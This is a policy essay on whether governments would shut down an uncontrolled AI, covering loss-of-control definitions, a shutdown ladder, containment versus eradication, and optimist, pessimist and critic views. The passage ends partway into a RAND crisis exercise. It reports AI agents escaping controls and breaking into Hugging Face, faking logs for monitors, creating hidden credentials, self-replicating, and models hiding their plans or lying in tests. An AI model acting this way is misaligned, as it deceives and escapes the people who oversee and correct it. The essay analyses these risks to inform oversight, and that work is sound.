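# Would Governments Shut Down an Uncontrolled AI? Willingness, International Cooperation and Acceptable Cost

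## What it means to lose control of an AI and to shut it down

AI researchers and governments use the term "loss of control" for a situation in which an AI system operates outside anyone's control and people could regain control only at very great cost or not at all. Such a system is an uncontrolled AI, which many writers call a "rogue AI". A shutdown is any act that stops the system from running. It can range from disabling one model to cutting off electricity or internet service to a whole region.

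In the early decades of computing, Alan Turing, I. J. Good and Norbert Wiener all raised the worry that people could lose control of AI. California's Senate Bill 53, enacted in 2025, counts loss of control among the incidents that developers of the most advanced models should identify and report. In the summer of 2026, AI agents belonging to OpenAI escaped their intended controls and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform where developers share models. How a government would respond to a worse case is now a practical question.

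### Definitions

The definition above comes from the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a review of the evidence by an international group of experts. The 2025 edition used the phrase "no clear path to regaining control", which *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) still uses. That phrase left it unclear whether control counts as lost when regaining it is possible but ruinously expensive. The newer definition clearly includes this case, which is the one where a government has a real choice to make.

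RAND, an American research organisation, uses a different definition. In *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents*, Somani, Friedman and colleagues (2025) define loss of control as a failure of human oversight to adequately constrain an autonomous, general-purpose AI, with unintended and potentially catastrophic results. This definition does not depend on how hard recovery would be, so an official who applied it could declare an emergency sooner. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI sets an even lower bar, which is met when humans lose the ability to "reliably direct, modify, or shut down a model". Two governments using different definitions could therefore disagree about whether the same event is a loss of control. Somani and colleagues also found no clear thresholds for when such an incident should trigger an emergency response.

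*Reframing AI Loss of Control* (Chin, Chiodo et al., 2026) argues that "loss of control" means little until one specifies who is in control and at what level. A developer may have lost all influence over a model while the owner of the building that houses it can still switch off the machines. This may not yet be a loss of control by the Safety Report's standard, which is whether *anyone* has control.

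Misuse differs from loss of control because a person is directing the system. As Sienicki and Sienicki (2026) note in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, misuse may begin with an AI that works exactly as intended. In an ordinary malfunction, the system does something wrong and its operator turns it off. Colgan, Bradley and colleagues (2026) separate both from loss of control in *Pulling the Plug on Rogue AI*, a Brown University white paper, for a practical reason: misuse and malfunction both have an owner whom the authorities can order to act. These categories can overlap, however. A person might deliberately instruct an AI to evade all human control, and the AI might carry on after the police have arrested that person.

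The Safety Report concentrates on *active* loss of control, in which an AI system undermines the measures meant to restrain it. It sets aside the *passive* kind, in which people hand over so many decisions to AI that they no longer direct their society. The Singapore document includes both. A shutdown order suits the active kind far better, because when a society has come to depend on thousands of useful systems, no single system is responsible for the loss of control.

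The Safety Report says an active loss of control requires an AI that has sufficient capabilities, tends to use them harmfully, and is deployed in a way that gives it the opportunity. Experts disagree about all three requirements, and some consider the scenario implausible. In February 2026, before the summer's incidents, the Report judged that existing systems showed early signs of the relevant capabilities, but not at a level that would enable loss of control.

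### Three degrees of severity

The term "loss of control" is of little use to officials if it covers both a deleted database and the end of humanity. *The Loss of Control Playbook* (Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues, 2025), from the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, tries to separate these outcomes. The paper reviews 130 works and identifies 40 scenarios that fit at least one of four official definitions. Only 12 describe the outcome concretely enough to estimate the economic damage. The paper rates these 12 by severity, meaning how many people suffer and how badly, and by persistence, meaning how hard it is to interrupt the harm. It uses these ratings to define three degrees of loss of control.

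*Deviation* covers events that cause limited harm and that people can easily stop. For example, a coding agent wiped a company's database after being told to change nothing, and an OpenAI agent bought goods when its user had asked it only to find the cheapest option. The upper limit is about $1.4 billion of damage, which is the inflation-adjusted value of the $1 billion threshold at which the US Department of Homeland Security began in 2011 to treat a cyberattack on data as a national-level event. Stix and colleagues do not regard deviation as loss of control proper.

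*Bounded loss of control* covers great damage that people can still contain, though doing so may require great sacrifices. Eight of the 12 scenarios are bounded, including engineered pandemics and the disruption of critical infrastructure. *Strict loss of control* is permanent and total, and the four scenarios in this category all end in human extinction.

The scheme's terms are useful, but its measurements are weak. It uses the same economic estimate for both scales, so the graph cannot distinguish a brief, expensive disaster from a persistent one that does little economic damage. An AI that has copied itself to a dozen servers but so far done no damage is highly persistent and not at all severe. It has no clear place on the chart, yet this may be the case where early action would help most. The mildest of the 12 scenarios costs about $30 billion, more than twenty times the threshold, so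 the literature describes almost nothing between those two figures, where a first serious incident might well fall.

The question of whether governments would shut down an AI matters almost only for bounded loss of control, because a deviation does not require government action and after a strict loss governments would have no decision left to make. But officials would have to decide whether to shut the AI down before they knew which degree they faced. Stix and colleagues warn that an event can escalate from one degree to the next, and that the moment when control was lost may be hard to identify even afterwards.

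### Where an AI runs

A trained model is a set of files containing its weights, the numbers produced by training. The files do nothing until someone loads them into the memory of suitable chips. Each set that is loaded and running is a copy, and the same files can be used to run any number of copies. An *agent* is a model connected to ordinary software that gives it tasks, lets it use tools such as a web browser, and stores its notes between steps.

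These parts can be in different places. *Signals in the Noise* (Bollinger, Aboserie and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes four arrangements: an agent may run in a company's cloud account, inside an online software product, partly on local machines and partly in the cloud, or entirely on hardware that its user owns. For the most capable models, the heavy computation nearly always happens in the data centres of a few large providers. An agent's software might therefore run on machines in several countries while all of its reasoning is computed on one company's chips. Bollinger and colleagues consider the provider the most reliable place to detect an AI outside human control. The provider is also well placed to stop one, since it can refuse the agent's requests.

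The provider loses that power once the weights are on machines it does not control. A thief may have taken them, a customer may hold them under licence, or the developer may have published them for anyone to download. As systems move onto local hardware, outsiders see less of what those systems do.

Training a model takes an enormous installation, but running one does not, and simple arithmetic shows why. A standard rule of thumb puts training at about six operations for each parameter (each number in the weights) and each token (a word or part of a word) of training text. Running the model takes about two operations per parameter for each token that it reads or writes. Take a hypothetical model with one trillion parameters and twenty trillion tokens of training text:

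- Training needs 6 × 10¹² × 2 × 10¹³, or about 1.2 × 10²⁶ operations.
- An agent that processes ten million tokens a day needs 2 × 10¹² × 10⁷, or 2 × 10¹⁹ operations a day.

The computation used to train the model could run that agent for six million days. At one byte per parameter, the weights take up about a terabyte of memory, so they fit on one or two servers with eight top-end chips each, whereas developers train such models on tens of thousands of chips.

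Colgan and colleagues point out that the sites that could run an AI system are more numerous, smaller and less visible than those that could have produced it. This makes an uncontrolled AI harder to find. A government may know every large training centre on its territory and still have no list of the places where a stolen copy could run. An AI acting on a large scale would be somewhat easier to find. Each server can do only so much work, so the AI would need many of them, and someone would have to pay for their electricity.

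Whether an AI could spread this way without human help is a separate question. The Safety Report cites a laboratory study in which a model, given the opportunity, copied what researchers had told it were its own weights onto new servers. The report also found that models could not reliably get past cloud companies' identity checks. But the replication tests it charts used Claude Sonnet 3.7 and GPT-4o, which are old enough to be a poor guide to the systems of late 2026.

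### The ladder of responses

Since an AI depends on software, accounts, buildings, cables and electricity, people can attack it at any of these points. Colgan and colleagues arrange the options in six steps, with cutting power last because it is the least precise and the most costly.

| Step | Who acts | Why it may fail |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Monitoring | The developer, or the company using the AI | The AI conceals its activity, or nobody is watching closely |
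| 2. Revoking credentials and disconnecting voluntarily | The developer or cloud provider | The AI holds passwords, access tokens or accounts that no human knows about |
| 3. Disabling the model | The developer | Copies already run on machines outside the developer's control |
| 4. Closing the facility | The data-centre operator | The operator is unwilling, unreachable or compromised, and a court order takes time |
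| 5. Cutting the facility's network by order | Network carriers, internet exchanges, the operator of the building | Every connection must go, each may belong to a different firm, and the legal powers are untested or ill-suited |
| 6. Cutting the power | The utility, grid operator or government | Backup generators keep the site running, or the AI uses computers abroad |

An invented case in the same paper, which doesn't assume superhuman intelligence, illustrates how quickly the lower steps can fail. A mid-sized firm licenses an advanced model, adapts it for commercial cyber operations and runs it in rented space at a shared data centre, so the machines' location is known. Over several weeks the agent gains unauthorised access to a few hundred organisations, including hospitals and utilities, and begins to extract payments disguised as consulting fees. Monitoring fails because the agent sends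 the firm false logs. Revoking credentials fails because the agent has created new ones under the firm's own billing account, and no complete list of them exists. Disabling the model fails because the licence gave the original developer no operational control over the adapted version. Only the firm, the data centre's operator and the courts are left to stop the agent.

The two lowest steps already look unreliable with real AI agents. Colgan and colleagues report signs that agents under test can get around monitoring, and that agents have acquired and used credentials unknown to their operators.

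Cutting power becomes relevant only when everything before it has failed. The paper gives four ways this could happen: the developer will not act, the developer cannot act, the AI has turned the developer's credentials and monitoring against it, or nobody can agree quickly enough that control is gone. These failures are not independent, because a capable AI could make all four more likely at once by deceiving or coercing the people in charge and falsifying what they see. The paper describes their coincidence as "the situation an adversarial system would try to arrange". If each failure had a one-in-ten chance of occurring, all four would coincide once in ten thousand cases if they were independent, and more often if an AI were causing them.

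Companies are trying to strengthen the lower steps. According to Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* (2026), OpenAI wants "fully autonomous shutdown procedures for severe issues". Automating shutdown would remove the delay while people argue, but it wouldn't stop copies running on someone else's machines. Companies may also be unwilling to shut down their own systems. *Can we just pull the plug?*, a web page that campaigns against the development of superhuman AI, argues that companies find it hard to turn off their own sources of revenue and have explained away earlier warning signs. The page is partisan, but companies do have a commercial incentive to keep their systems running.

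Private firms, not governments, control the first five steps in the table, and a utility or grid operator would normally carry out even the sixth. Whether a government would shut down an AI therefore depends mostly on whether it would order, persuade or compel companies to do so, and whether they would comply in time.

### Containment and eradication

Stopping an AI and getting rid of it are separate tasks. Containment prevents the AI from spreading or acting further, and eradication removes every working copy. Computer security specialists have long treated these as successive stages of handling an intrusion. Gruetzemacher (2026) applies the same sequence to AI in *AI Loss of Control Incident Management*, calling eradication "threat neutralization".

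All six steps of the Brown ladder are containment measures. Even a successful power cut leaves the weights intact on the storage drives, so the AI could start again when the power returns. To eradicate it, someone would have to find every copy of the weights and erase or destroy it.

Gruetzemacher argues that a government that lifts containment before eradication is complete returns to where it was before containment began. An AI that resists removal might leave dormant copies behind, and it would be hard to prove that none remain. The one sure remedy he names is to keep the containment measures in place indefinitely or replace the affected equipment altogether, and he doubts that any society would choose it unless the damage had approached an existential scale. Society's losses from containment grow each day, so the total depends on how soon someone can say with confidence that the last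 copy is gone.

Some incidents are easier to stop. Gruetzemacher separates *adversarial* incidents, in which the AI works against the response, from *accidental* ones, in which several systems interact too fast for people to intervene. For accidental incidents he recommends circuit breakers, which are automatic cut-offs that operators can quickly reset, like trading halts on a stock exchange. The danger may pass once the systems stop reacting to one another. Adversarial incidents need deliberate escalation, and officials would have to keep each measure in place until they had verified that the threat was over.

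### One site or many

Most disagreement about whether a shutdown would work stems from an unstated assumption about where the AI is running. President Trump, quoted by Axios, said that "we always have something to stop them". He has a fair case if the AI runs at one known site, because the machines have an address and an owner, a single country has jurisdiction, and a shutdown mainly harms the other customers of that data centre. Axios replies that very strong systems run across many computers, so there is no single place to switch them off.

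Colgan and colleagues limit their analysis to agents that cannot quickly re-establish themselves elsewhere, and they accept that some agents seem able to move rapidly to almost any device. Even a lawful and well-executed shutdown works only if people can detect the AI, decide to shut it down and carry out the order in less time than the AI needs to start again somewhere else.

Gruetzemacher adds a second dimension, the AI's ability. He describes a brief period after a highly capable system escapes when it still depends on a few identifiable computers. If it isn't stopped then, it may become deeply embedded in infrastructure and actively resist removal, which is his worst case. A weak system with no foothold is only a nuisance, but a large number of weak agents spread over cloud accounts and consumer devices can also be very hard to eradicate.

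Shutting down an AI costs more once it has spread from one site to many. Gruetzemacher expects the cost to jump sharply, because an AI that has spread beyond one data centre is unlikely to occupy just two or three. Governments would then have to target whole networks or power systems instead of a single building, and the most discussed extreme is an internet shutdown. Foreign governments would also become involved. If working copies are running in ten countries and only nine of them act, the tenth country's inaction can undo the work of the rest. Economists call this a weakest-link problem.

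Many cases could fall between these two pictures. A model that needs a large server cannot run on a phone, so an AI that had spread widely might still occupy only the data centres of a few providers in a few countries. Shutting it down would be hard for diplomats and police, but they would have a limited number of sites to deal with. How long that remains true depends on how capable the models that fit on ordinary hardware become.

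A government that faced an uncontrolled AI would have to work out where it was and how fast it could move, probably from poor information. The outcome would then depend on whether the government would act, whether other countries would cooperate, what the shutdown would cost, and how much of that cost governments and their citizens would accept.

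## Three views of what governments would do

No government has yet had to stop an uncontrolled AI that was doing great damage, so predictions of what one would do rest on historical analogies, models of incentives and the smaller incidents of 2026. Writers on the subject fall roughly into three camps. Optimists expect governments to act once they see serious harm. Pessimists expect them to act too late, or to find that they no longer can. Critics of shutdown powers think officials are more likely to misuse a broad power to switch off AI than to use it to stop a dangerous system.

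Much of this writing is about whether governments could halt the *development* of dangerous AI, not whether they would shut down an AI that is already uncontrolled. Both questions involve the same chips, companies and rival states, but the incentives differ. Governments would have to give up something they want to halt development, whereas no government wants an AI that nobody controls, so an argument about one question may not hold for the other.

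### Governments would act once they saw harm

An AI outside anyone's control doesn't take orders from any government, so no state gains by leaving it running. *An AI 'Kill Switch'*, by ControlAI, a group that campaigns for limits on advanced AI, builds on this shared interest and proposes a hotline between world leaders, modelled on the one between Moscow and Washington. A leader with evidence that systems above a certain size were catastrophically dangerous would warn the others, and they would all switch off systems near that size. ControlAI also wants regular drills, such as a five-minute shutdown of all advanced AI services every six months, with penalties for anyone who failed to take part.

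Governments also have long experience of taking dangerous things out of use. Representative Ted Lieu (2026), in *AI is already too powerful*, points out that factories, subways, power grids and jet skis have kill switches, and that American agencies already order contaminated food off the shelves and recall unsafe cars. Lieu is a sponsor of the AI Kill Switch Act, a bill that would let the Department of Homeland Security order developers to slow or shut down their most powerful systems. A recall is not a close match for an AI shutdown, since an uncontrolled AI could copy itself. The bans on chemical weapons and the treaties on nuclear arms are closer in scale. *Isn't this handing too much power to governments?*, a page on the website of Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, cites both as proof that states can restrict a dangerous technology without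 becoming totalitarian. Yudkowsky and Soares are pessimistic about what governments will do by default, but not about what they have the power to do.

The same page argues that a ban would be fairly easy to enforce today, because building a leading AI takes an extraordinary number of specialised chips and a huge amount of electricity. Optimists can extend this argument to a shutdown, since officials would know where to start if most of the world's AI computing power is in a modest number of large data centres.

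The last part of the optimistic case is that a *warning shot* might make governments more willing to act. A warning shot is an AI incident that does harm, but not irreparable harm, and so alerts governments and the public to a larger danger. *Preparing for a Warning Shot*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, describes governments as reactive by design. Politicians struggle to justify regulating an abstract and unlikely risk, even when the expected benefits are large. After an incident, they can respond to a failure that has already happened rather than to a prediction. Pauses and compulsory oversight, which look politically impossible now, might then become open to discussion.

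The events of 2026 lend this some support. On 12 June the US Commerce Department issued an export-control directive that led to Anthropic's two most powerful models going offline, after officials concluded that the models' safeguards were too weak to prevent catastrophic cyberattacks. In July, Lieu and the Republican Nathaniel Moran introduced their bill two days after OpenAI disclosed the break-in at Hugging Face. Their announcement, *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, 2026), cites an AI Policy Institute poll in which 86 per cent of voters supported requiring a guaranteed ability to shut such systems down. Voters give up nothing by agreeing that companies should have an off switch, so the poll doesn't show that they would accept losing a service they use every day.

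Much of the optimistic case depends on warning shots, which are probably its weakest premise. In *Warning Shots Probably Wouldn't Change The Picture Much*, Soares, posting under the name So8res (2022), used COVID-19 as a test case. The pandemic killed tens of millions of people and cost trillions of dollars, and nobody could rule out a laboratory leak as its origin. Few people had any stake in gain-of-function research, which makes viruses more dangerous to study them, so banning it should have been easy, but no global ban followed. Soares concluded that governments would do no better with AI, where the commercial interests are enormous and the danger is harder to explain.

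Readers who replied to *Warning Shots Probably Wouldn't Change The Picture Much* objected that COVID-19 is only one example. Some said governments had handled nuclear non-proliferation better, even though it was a harder problem. Others answered that the superpowers wanted to stop nuclear weapons from spreading and could coerce smaller states. One recalled the researcher Anders Sandberg concluding that things are easy to ban when nobody really wants them. If that rule holds, a ban on AI development would probably be hard to achieve, but shutting down an escaped AI should be easier, since nobody wants one. The pandemic also suggests this, since governments did little to prevent the next outbreak but closed schools, businesses and borders within weeks during the emergency.

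A government can respond only to a warning that it recognises. A comment under *The Myth of AI Warning Shots as Cavalry* quotes the pseudonymous writer Gwern, who was reacting to the erratic behaviour of Microsoft's Bing chatbot in 2023. He wrote that a warning shot is "a conclusion, not a fact or observation", and that what alarms one person is a minor bug to another. *Warning Shots for AI Existential Risk* lists conditions that an incident would have to meet to work as a warning. It must come early enough, make a strong impression, happen suddenly and surprise people. The public must blame AI for it and react by wanting less AI. Someone must also have a policy ready.

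The post applies most of these conditions to pandemics, military uses and cyberattacks on infrastructure, and finds problems in every case. After an AI-assisted pandemic, investigators might never establish that AI was involved, and companies could present better AI as the cure. A cyberattack could likewise lead to more spending on AI for defence. In July 2026 an attack disrupted water utilities in Minnesota, and nobody had confirmed what part AI played. The post leaves the case of an escaped AI for future work. Blame might be easier to assign in that case, because investigators could trace the attack to a particular model, as they did after the Hugging Face break-in.

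Even a warning that everyone recognised might not slow the race to build more powerful AI. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) models two rivals racing to build artificial general intelligence, where a disaster would hurt both, whoever caused it. A simplified example with invented numbers shows the logic:

- Winning is worth 100, coming second is worth nothing, and a disaster costs each side 100. The winner's AI has a one-in-ten chance of causing a disaster.
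- The winner expects 90 − 10 = 80 and the loser expects −10, so winning is better by 90.
- A warning shot convinces both sides that a disaster would cost 500. The winner now expects 90 − 50 = 40 and the loser −50. Both are worse off, but winning is still better by 90.

The pressure to win the race hasn't changed. If each side also thinks its rival is twice as likely as itself to cause a disaster, the advantage of winning rises from 100 to 140, and the warning shot speeds up the race. According to the paper, a severe enough shock could still lead governments to change these payoffs, for instance by making developers liable for the damage. This incentive to race is a good reason to doubt that a warning shot would stop development. It is a much weaker reason to doubt that governments would shut down an AI that has already escaped, because leaving that AI running wouldn't help anyone win.

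The Kill Switch Act is weaker evidence for the optimists. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) reported in late November that the bill was still in committee four months after its introduction, though Lieu hoped to pass it before the session ended. The bill also excludes incidents during structured testing and models not offered to outsiders, so it might not have covered the breach that prompted it. An optimist can reply that the June directive needed no new law, but Anthropic still controlled its models then, so the directive shows only that a government will act when one company can carry out the order.

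### Governments would act too late

In *The Closing Window*, Peter Barnett (2026) asks whether governments that decided to restrain AI would still be able to do so. He works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, as do Yudkowsky and Soares, so his agreement with them is not independent confirmation. He says restraint would require governments to cap the computing power used in training, gather AI chips into monitored data centres, track new chips, restrict some research and let rivals verify all of this. He lists 15 developments that could make this plan unworkable, and judges four of them reversible, six difficult to reverse and five almost impossible to reverse.

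He sorts the 15 into four groups. The first is the spread of hardware. Smugglers move chips without leaving records, governments may stockpile them before a ban, and armies may refuse to admit inspectors to their data centres. The absolute number of untracked chips matters more than the share that governments can track. Even if 95 per cent of the world's AI chips were in known buildings, the remaining 5 per cent might be enough to train or run a dangerous model.

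Better algorithms could defeat the cap on training even if the hardware stayed where it was. Barnett cites estimates that the computing power needed to reach a given level of ability falls by a factor of between 3 and 60 each year. If a dangerous model takes 100,000 chips to train today, 100 chips could train it in the same time after about 20 months at the faster rate, or a little over six years at the slower one. That range is too wide to be much use for planning, but even six years is shorter than a typical official's career. Barnett rates continued algorithmic progress as almost impossible to reverse, because nobody can make researchers forget a method.

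The third group matters most for shutdown. It covers the creation of a catastrophically dangerous model, the release of its weights, and the release of a model that can acquire computers and copy itself without human help. Barnett rates all three as almost impossible to reverse. Training alone creates a lasting problem, because it ordinarily spreads copies of the weights over many chips and saves more along the way. Even if a government found the model and its developer deleted every copy, the government could not prove this to a rival state, since the developer could have hidden a copy beforehand. Barnett calls verifiable deletion an unsolved problem. He doubts that even the most extreme measures, such as shutting down the internet, would be certain to stop a model that had escaped and could replicate.

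Barnett's fourth group is political and includes company lobbying, war between the United States and China, and public dependence on AI. From the whole list he develops the idea of a *point of no return*, after which restraint is no longer feasible. He argues that nobody knows where these points are, because no one can say how many untracked chips would be too many or predict, before a model is trained, what it will be able to do. Governments may therefore discover a point of no return only after passing it, so Barnett advises them to act before they have clear evidence.

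Yudkowsky and Soares give a different reason why governments would act too late. In *Can we just pull the plug?* they argue that an AI more capable than people would understand that people might switch it off, so it would have a strong reason to behave well and hide its plans until switching it off no longer worked. By the time its operators noticed an escape, it could be running in a hostile state's data centre, or as smaller copies on stolen computers. On this account, the incident that alerted the government would come too late for it to shut the AI down.

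Any warning shot must therefore come from a much weaker system. In *Will there be warning shots?*, another page from the same site, Yudkowsky and Soares expect people to draw the wrong lesson from it. If a terrorist used AI to make a biological weapon, developers might say that the danger came from bad users and that the world needed better AI for defence. Danger also need not grow in proportion to ability. An AI a tenth of the way to superintelligence doesn't destroy a tenth of the planet, so governments may see no unambiguous warning until it is too late.

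Economic dependence could delay a government even if the AI made no attempt to hide. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) describes how this dependence might develop. Firms hand routine work to AI because it is faster, and their competitors must then do the same to keep up. People can no longer follow what the systems are doing without using still more AI. Eventually AI resembles the electricity grid, which a government could in principle switch off, but only by causing immense damage. Armed forces that rely on automated defences would face the same problem. *Confronting Catastrophic Risk* (2025), a paper on international law, warns that once an AI is part of power grids, communications and finance, shutting it down may be impossible without disrupting civilisation. Sienicki and Sienicki point out that an organisation in this position can keep its legal authority and physical access and still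 be unable to use them.

The obvious weak point in the argument about hiding is that it depends on AI going from too weak to escape to too capable to catch, with little in between. The agents that broke into Hugging Face were in between. They got out of their test environment and cooperated with one another, but people still found out. Another system of middling ability might escape and do visible damage but still be possible to stop, which is roughly what Stix and colleagues mean by a bounded loss of control. The argument is also hard to test, because an AI that is hiding well looks the same from outside as one with nothing to hide.

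Yudkowsky and Soares reply that people have already seen intermediate cases and were not alarmed. Models have lied to their developers and tried to escape in laboratory tests, and companies have called the tests contrived. Each new attempt is only slightly more competent than the last, so it is never treated as news. Developers then retrain the model until the bad behaviour becomes rare, without finding out what went wrong, whereas engineers did find out after the fire that killed the crew of Apollo 1. Yudkowsky and Soares wrote this in August 2025, and it became less persuasive in the summer of 2026, when American officials did react to what models could do. They also concede that governments which had prepared could make good use of a warning shot. Their example is the US invasion of Iraq, for which officials who already wanted to topple the Iraqi government used the largely unrelated attacks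 of 11 September 2001 as their opportunity.

Nobody can check Barnett's claim about thresholds, because nobody can locate them. Someone could have made the same argument five years ago and could make it again in five years' time. He answers that the measures he recommends, such as tracking chips and requiring new ones to report their location, impose a relatively small burden and keep governments' options open. That is reasonable if the burden is small, but chip buyers and governments with secret data centres may not think it is. He also concedes a good deal to the optimists. The vast majority of AI computing power is still in relatively few large data centres, a handful of factories make nearly all advanced chips, and the United States and the Soviet Union accepted intrusive nuclear inspections despite deep distrust. In his account, governments could still act now, but waiting is dangerous.

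Society's dependence on AI may also be a weaker obstacle to shutting down one model than to shutting down all AI, which would be very disruptive. An uncontrolled AI might be one model among several, and a hospital that relies on it can switch to another if it has kept one ready. Sienicki and Sienicki recommend independent fallback systems, staff who can still do the work themselves and rehearsed procedures for changing over. If organisations adopt these measures, switching off one system could become less disruptive even as society uses more AI. However, they have a commercial reason not to, because a fallback costs money every year and may never be needed.

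### Broad shutdown powers would do more harm than good

Critics of shutdown powers base their objections on how governments ordinarily behave. In Reason's *'AI Kill Switch Act' Won't Stop Rogue AI*, Adam Thierer, a technology policy analyst at the R Street Institute, a Washington think tank, says companies may sometimes need to turn off their own systems. But he says the government is very unlikely to be able to use a shutdown law quickly enough to deal with a cyber intrusion. He thinks officials are far more likely to misuse it or cause unforeseen problems. He also doubts that the Hugging Face breach justified the bill. As he describes it, someone directed a system to do something, and it did so by finding weaknesses in software.

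The comparison behind this can be put as an inequality. A shutdown power is worth having if

p × q × B > m × H

where *p* is the yearly chance of a real emergency, *q* is the chance that a government order stops an AI which its developer could not or would not stop, and *B* is the damage avoided. On the other side, *m* is the yearly chance of misuse and *H* is the harm it does. Thierer thinks *q* is very small and *m* is not. He gives no figures, and the answer is sensitive to them. Suppose, purely for illustration, that *p* is 1 per cent, *q* is 5 per cent, *B* is $1 trillion, *m* is 5 per cent and *H* is $20 billion. On average the power then prevents $500 million of damage a year and causes $1 billion. If *q* is 20 per cent instead, it prevents $2 billion and is worth having. Someone who believes that an uncontrolled AI could kill everyone will put *B* so high that almost any value of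 *q* is enough.

Thierer has further objections that don't depend on an emergency:

- Companies might do the minimum that the law requires and stop competing on safety, which would create a "false baseline of safety".
- American law doesn't reach Chinese systems, so it could burden American developers without removing the danger. Thierer compares this with commercial drones, where he blames American paperwork for letting China dominate the market.
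- A switch over a communications technology gives the government a means of suppressing speech. Similar fears helped to defeat a 2010 proposal for an American "internet kill switch".

Kevin Frazier takes a more moderate position in an October 2026 article for the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank. He accepts that a malign AI might one day justify emergency powers, but he worries that public fear will lead officials to use them too early. He cites a poll in which 17 per cent of Americans thought it almost certain that advanced AI would destroy humanity, and another 46 per cent thought this significantly or moderately likely. Many American states have emergency laws written for floods, fires and enemy attacks, and some of these laws cover any "man-made" event that threatens life or property. Many of the laws allow a governor who has declared an emergency to suspend regulations, restrict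 movement and take over private property.

COVID-19 is Frazier's main evidence, and he draws a different lesson from it than Soares does. During the pandemic the Michigan Supreme Court struck down a 1945 law that had let the governor extend an emergency indefinitely. In 2021 Pennsylvania's voters limited declarations to 21 days unless the legislature extended them, and Kentucky and Ohio passed limits of their own. These reforms came after governors had already used the powers, when the issue had become partisan. Frazier wants legislators to set four limits before an AI emergency occurs:

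1. The trigger should be objective. Public anxiety or a company's internal warning should not be enough. A technical body independent of the company involved might first have to find, for example, that an AI had disrupted the power grid.
2. The legislature should have to approve the declaration within a short period, such as 14 days, or it lapses.
3. Each declaration should last for a fixed time, and every renewal should need a new vote and new evidence.
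4. The law should list which powers apply to AI incidents and leave out the most sweeping, such as taking over property or suspending unrelated laws.

Frazier argues that the need for speed in an emergency is no objection to these limits, because none of them stops a governor from responding in the first hours. This is convincing for the second and third limits, which apply after the response has begun. It is less convincing for the first, because an independent body needs time to reach a finding, and the AI may be falsifying the evidence. The fourth could also remove a power that officials turn out to need. If a data-centre operator refused to close its site, taking over the building might be the only remaining way to stop the AI without cutting the network or the electricity. A fixed expiry date is also risky, because legislators who had seen no harm for two weeks might well let containment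 end before eradication was complete, which is the mistake Gruetzemacher warned against. But they could also renew the declaration, and Frazier's limits would at least make them look at the evidence again.

The Internet Governance Project, a group of academics who study internet policy, is similarly sceptical about international action. Responding to a June 2026 statement in which Anthropic said the world should have the option of pausing the development of the most advanced AI, the group argues that a pause works only if every government and every firm in the computer industry complies. The United States, China, Russia, India, Israel and the European Union don't trust one another enough for that, and none would want to let the others inspect its most advanced technology. Each would gain by cheating while the rest held back. Even if inspectors could reliably detect cheating, nobody could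 force a powerful state to stop. A working pause would also require surveillance of computing worldwide, which the group regards as a harm in itself. When the group earlier promoted a neutral international body to establish who was behind cyberattacks, it learned that the hard part was persuading rival states to commit to one.

This is a strong argument against a pause, but it applies only partly to a shutdown. A pause requires each state to give up a military and commercial advantage for years while its rivals are tempted to cheat. Removing an escaped AI could be over much sooner and would deprive no government of anything it controls. The critics could reply that other states would still have to believe that an AI had escaped. China might suspect that an American request to close data centres was aimed at Chinese industry, and it would have no way to check that the Americans had deleted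 their own copies. The group also doubts the danger itself, and has published research disputing that AI which improves its own software would become an autonomous, all-powerful system. A government that shared this doubt would see little reason to accept the losses from a shutdown.

The June directive suggests that the government would intervene in AI even without a broad statute. The critics assume otherwise, and this is their weakest assumption. Lieu argues that existing powers are not enough, because officials used a trade law that nobody had designed for AI emergencies, and it gave them no option between doing nothing and a shutdown felt around the world. If governments will act anyway, a narrow law with graduated steps might lead to less abuse than no law. Frazier would probably accept this, since he too wants the rules written in advance. Thierer's objections apply more strongly to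 the federal bill, which would let one department order a shutdown.

### Where the views part

These camps agree on more than their tone suggests. Lieu, Barnett, Yudkowsky, Soares and Frazier all want governments to decide before an emergency how they would respond. Their predictions are partly compatible. A government could act quickly, as the optimists expect, but badly, as the critics fear. It could also switch off many harmless systems and still miss the dangerous one. The camps do disagree on four points, which evidence can help settle.

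One disagreement is over whether officials would recognize a serious incident. Optimists assume they would. Pessimists expect a capable AI to conceal it, or companies to explain it away, and critics expect officials to see emergencies that aren't there. Lowering the threshold for action would catch more real threats but also produce more false alarms. Exercises in which officials respond to invented crises, such as those run by RAND, give some idea of whether missed threats or false alarms are more likely.

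Governments also need the legal and physical means to stop an AI. Lawyers would have to judge whether existing law is adequate. The optimists are probably right that governments could physically stop an AI confined to a few known data centres, but Barnett's pessimism is much harder to rebut once the AI has spread.

The main uncertainty about cooperation is whether states would treat an uncontrolled AI as a common enemy or as part of their rivalry. The Internet Governance Project's argument about cheating is strongest for a long halt in which each state gives up something valuable. It is weaker for a brief operation against an AI that threatens everyone, if other governments believe the threat is real.

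Governments' willingness to act also depends on how much disruption a shutdown would cause. Officials could shut down one model for a day on a suspicion, because a mistake would do limited harm. Before cutting off a country's internet for a month, they would want to be nearly certain it was necessary, and they might not have time to reach that point if the AI was still spreading.

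## Whether governments would see the danger and decide to act

A government can't order a shutdown until it knows that an AI is out of control, and even then it may hesitate. The evidence on both points comes from crisis exercises that RAND ran in 2025 and from two unrelated cases in the summer of 2026, when OpenAI lost track of its own agents and the US government made Anthropic withdraw two models.

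### RAND's Robot Insurgency exercises

*Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes four runs of a scenario called Robot Insurgency, which RAND held over two months starting in spring 2025. Each run lasted two hours and needed no preparation. The players played members of the National Security Council's Principals Committee, the senior officials who advise the US president in a crisis. A facilitator played the National Security Advisor. RAND set the crisis 12 to 18 months in the future and told the players to assume that technology and world politics had changed little.

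In the first turn, a cyberattack strikes driverless vehicles, drones, robots and the control systems of water and power supplies. It kills 26 people in Los Angeles and causes disruption across the United States, while intelligence agencies report similar attacks worldwide. Nobody knows who is responsible. In the second turn, a week later, officials have confirmation that autonomous AI agents carried out the attack. The agents are spreading through digital systems around the world and have begun taking over factories. They have no known motive and don't communicate with anyone.

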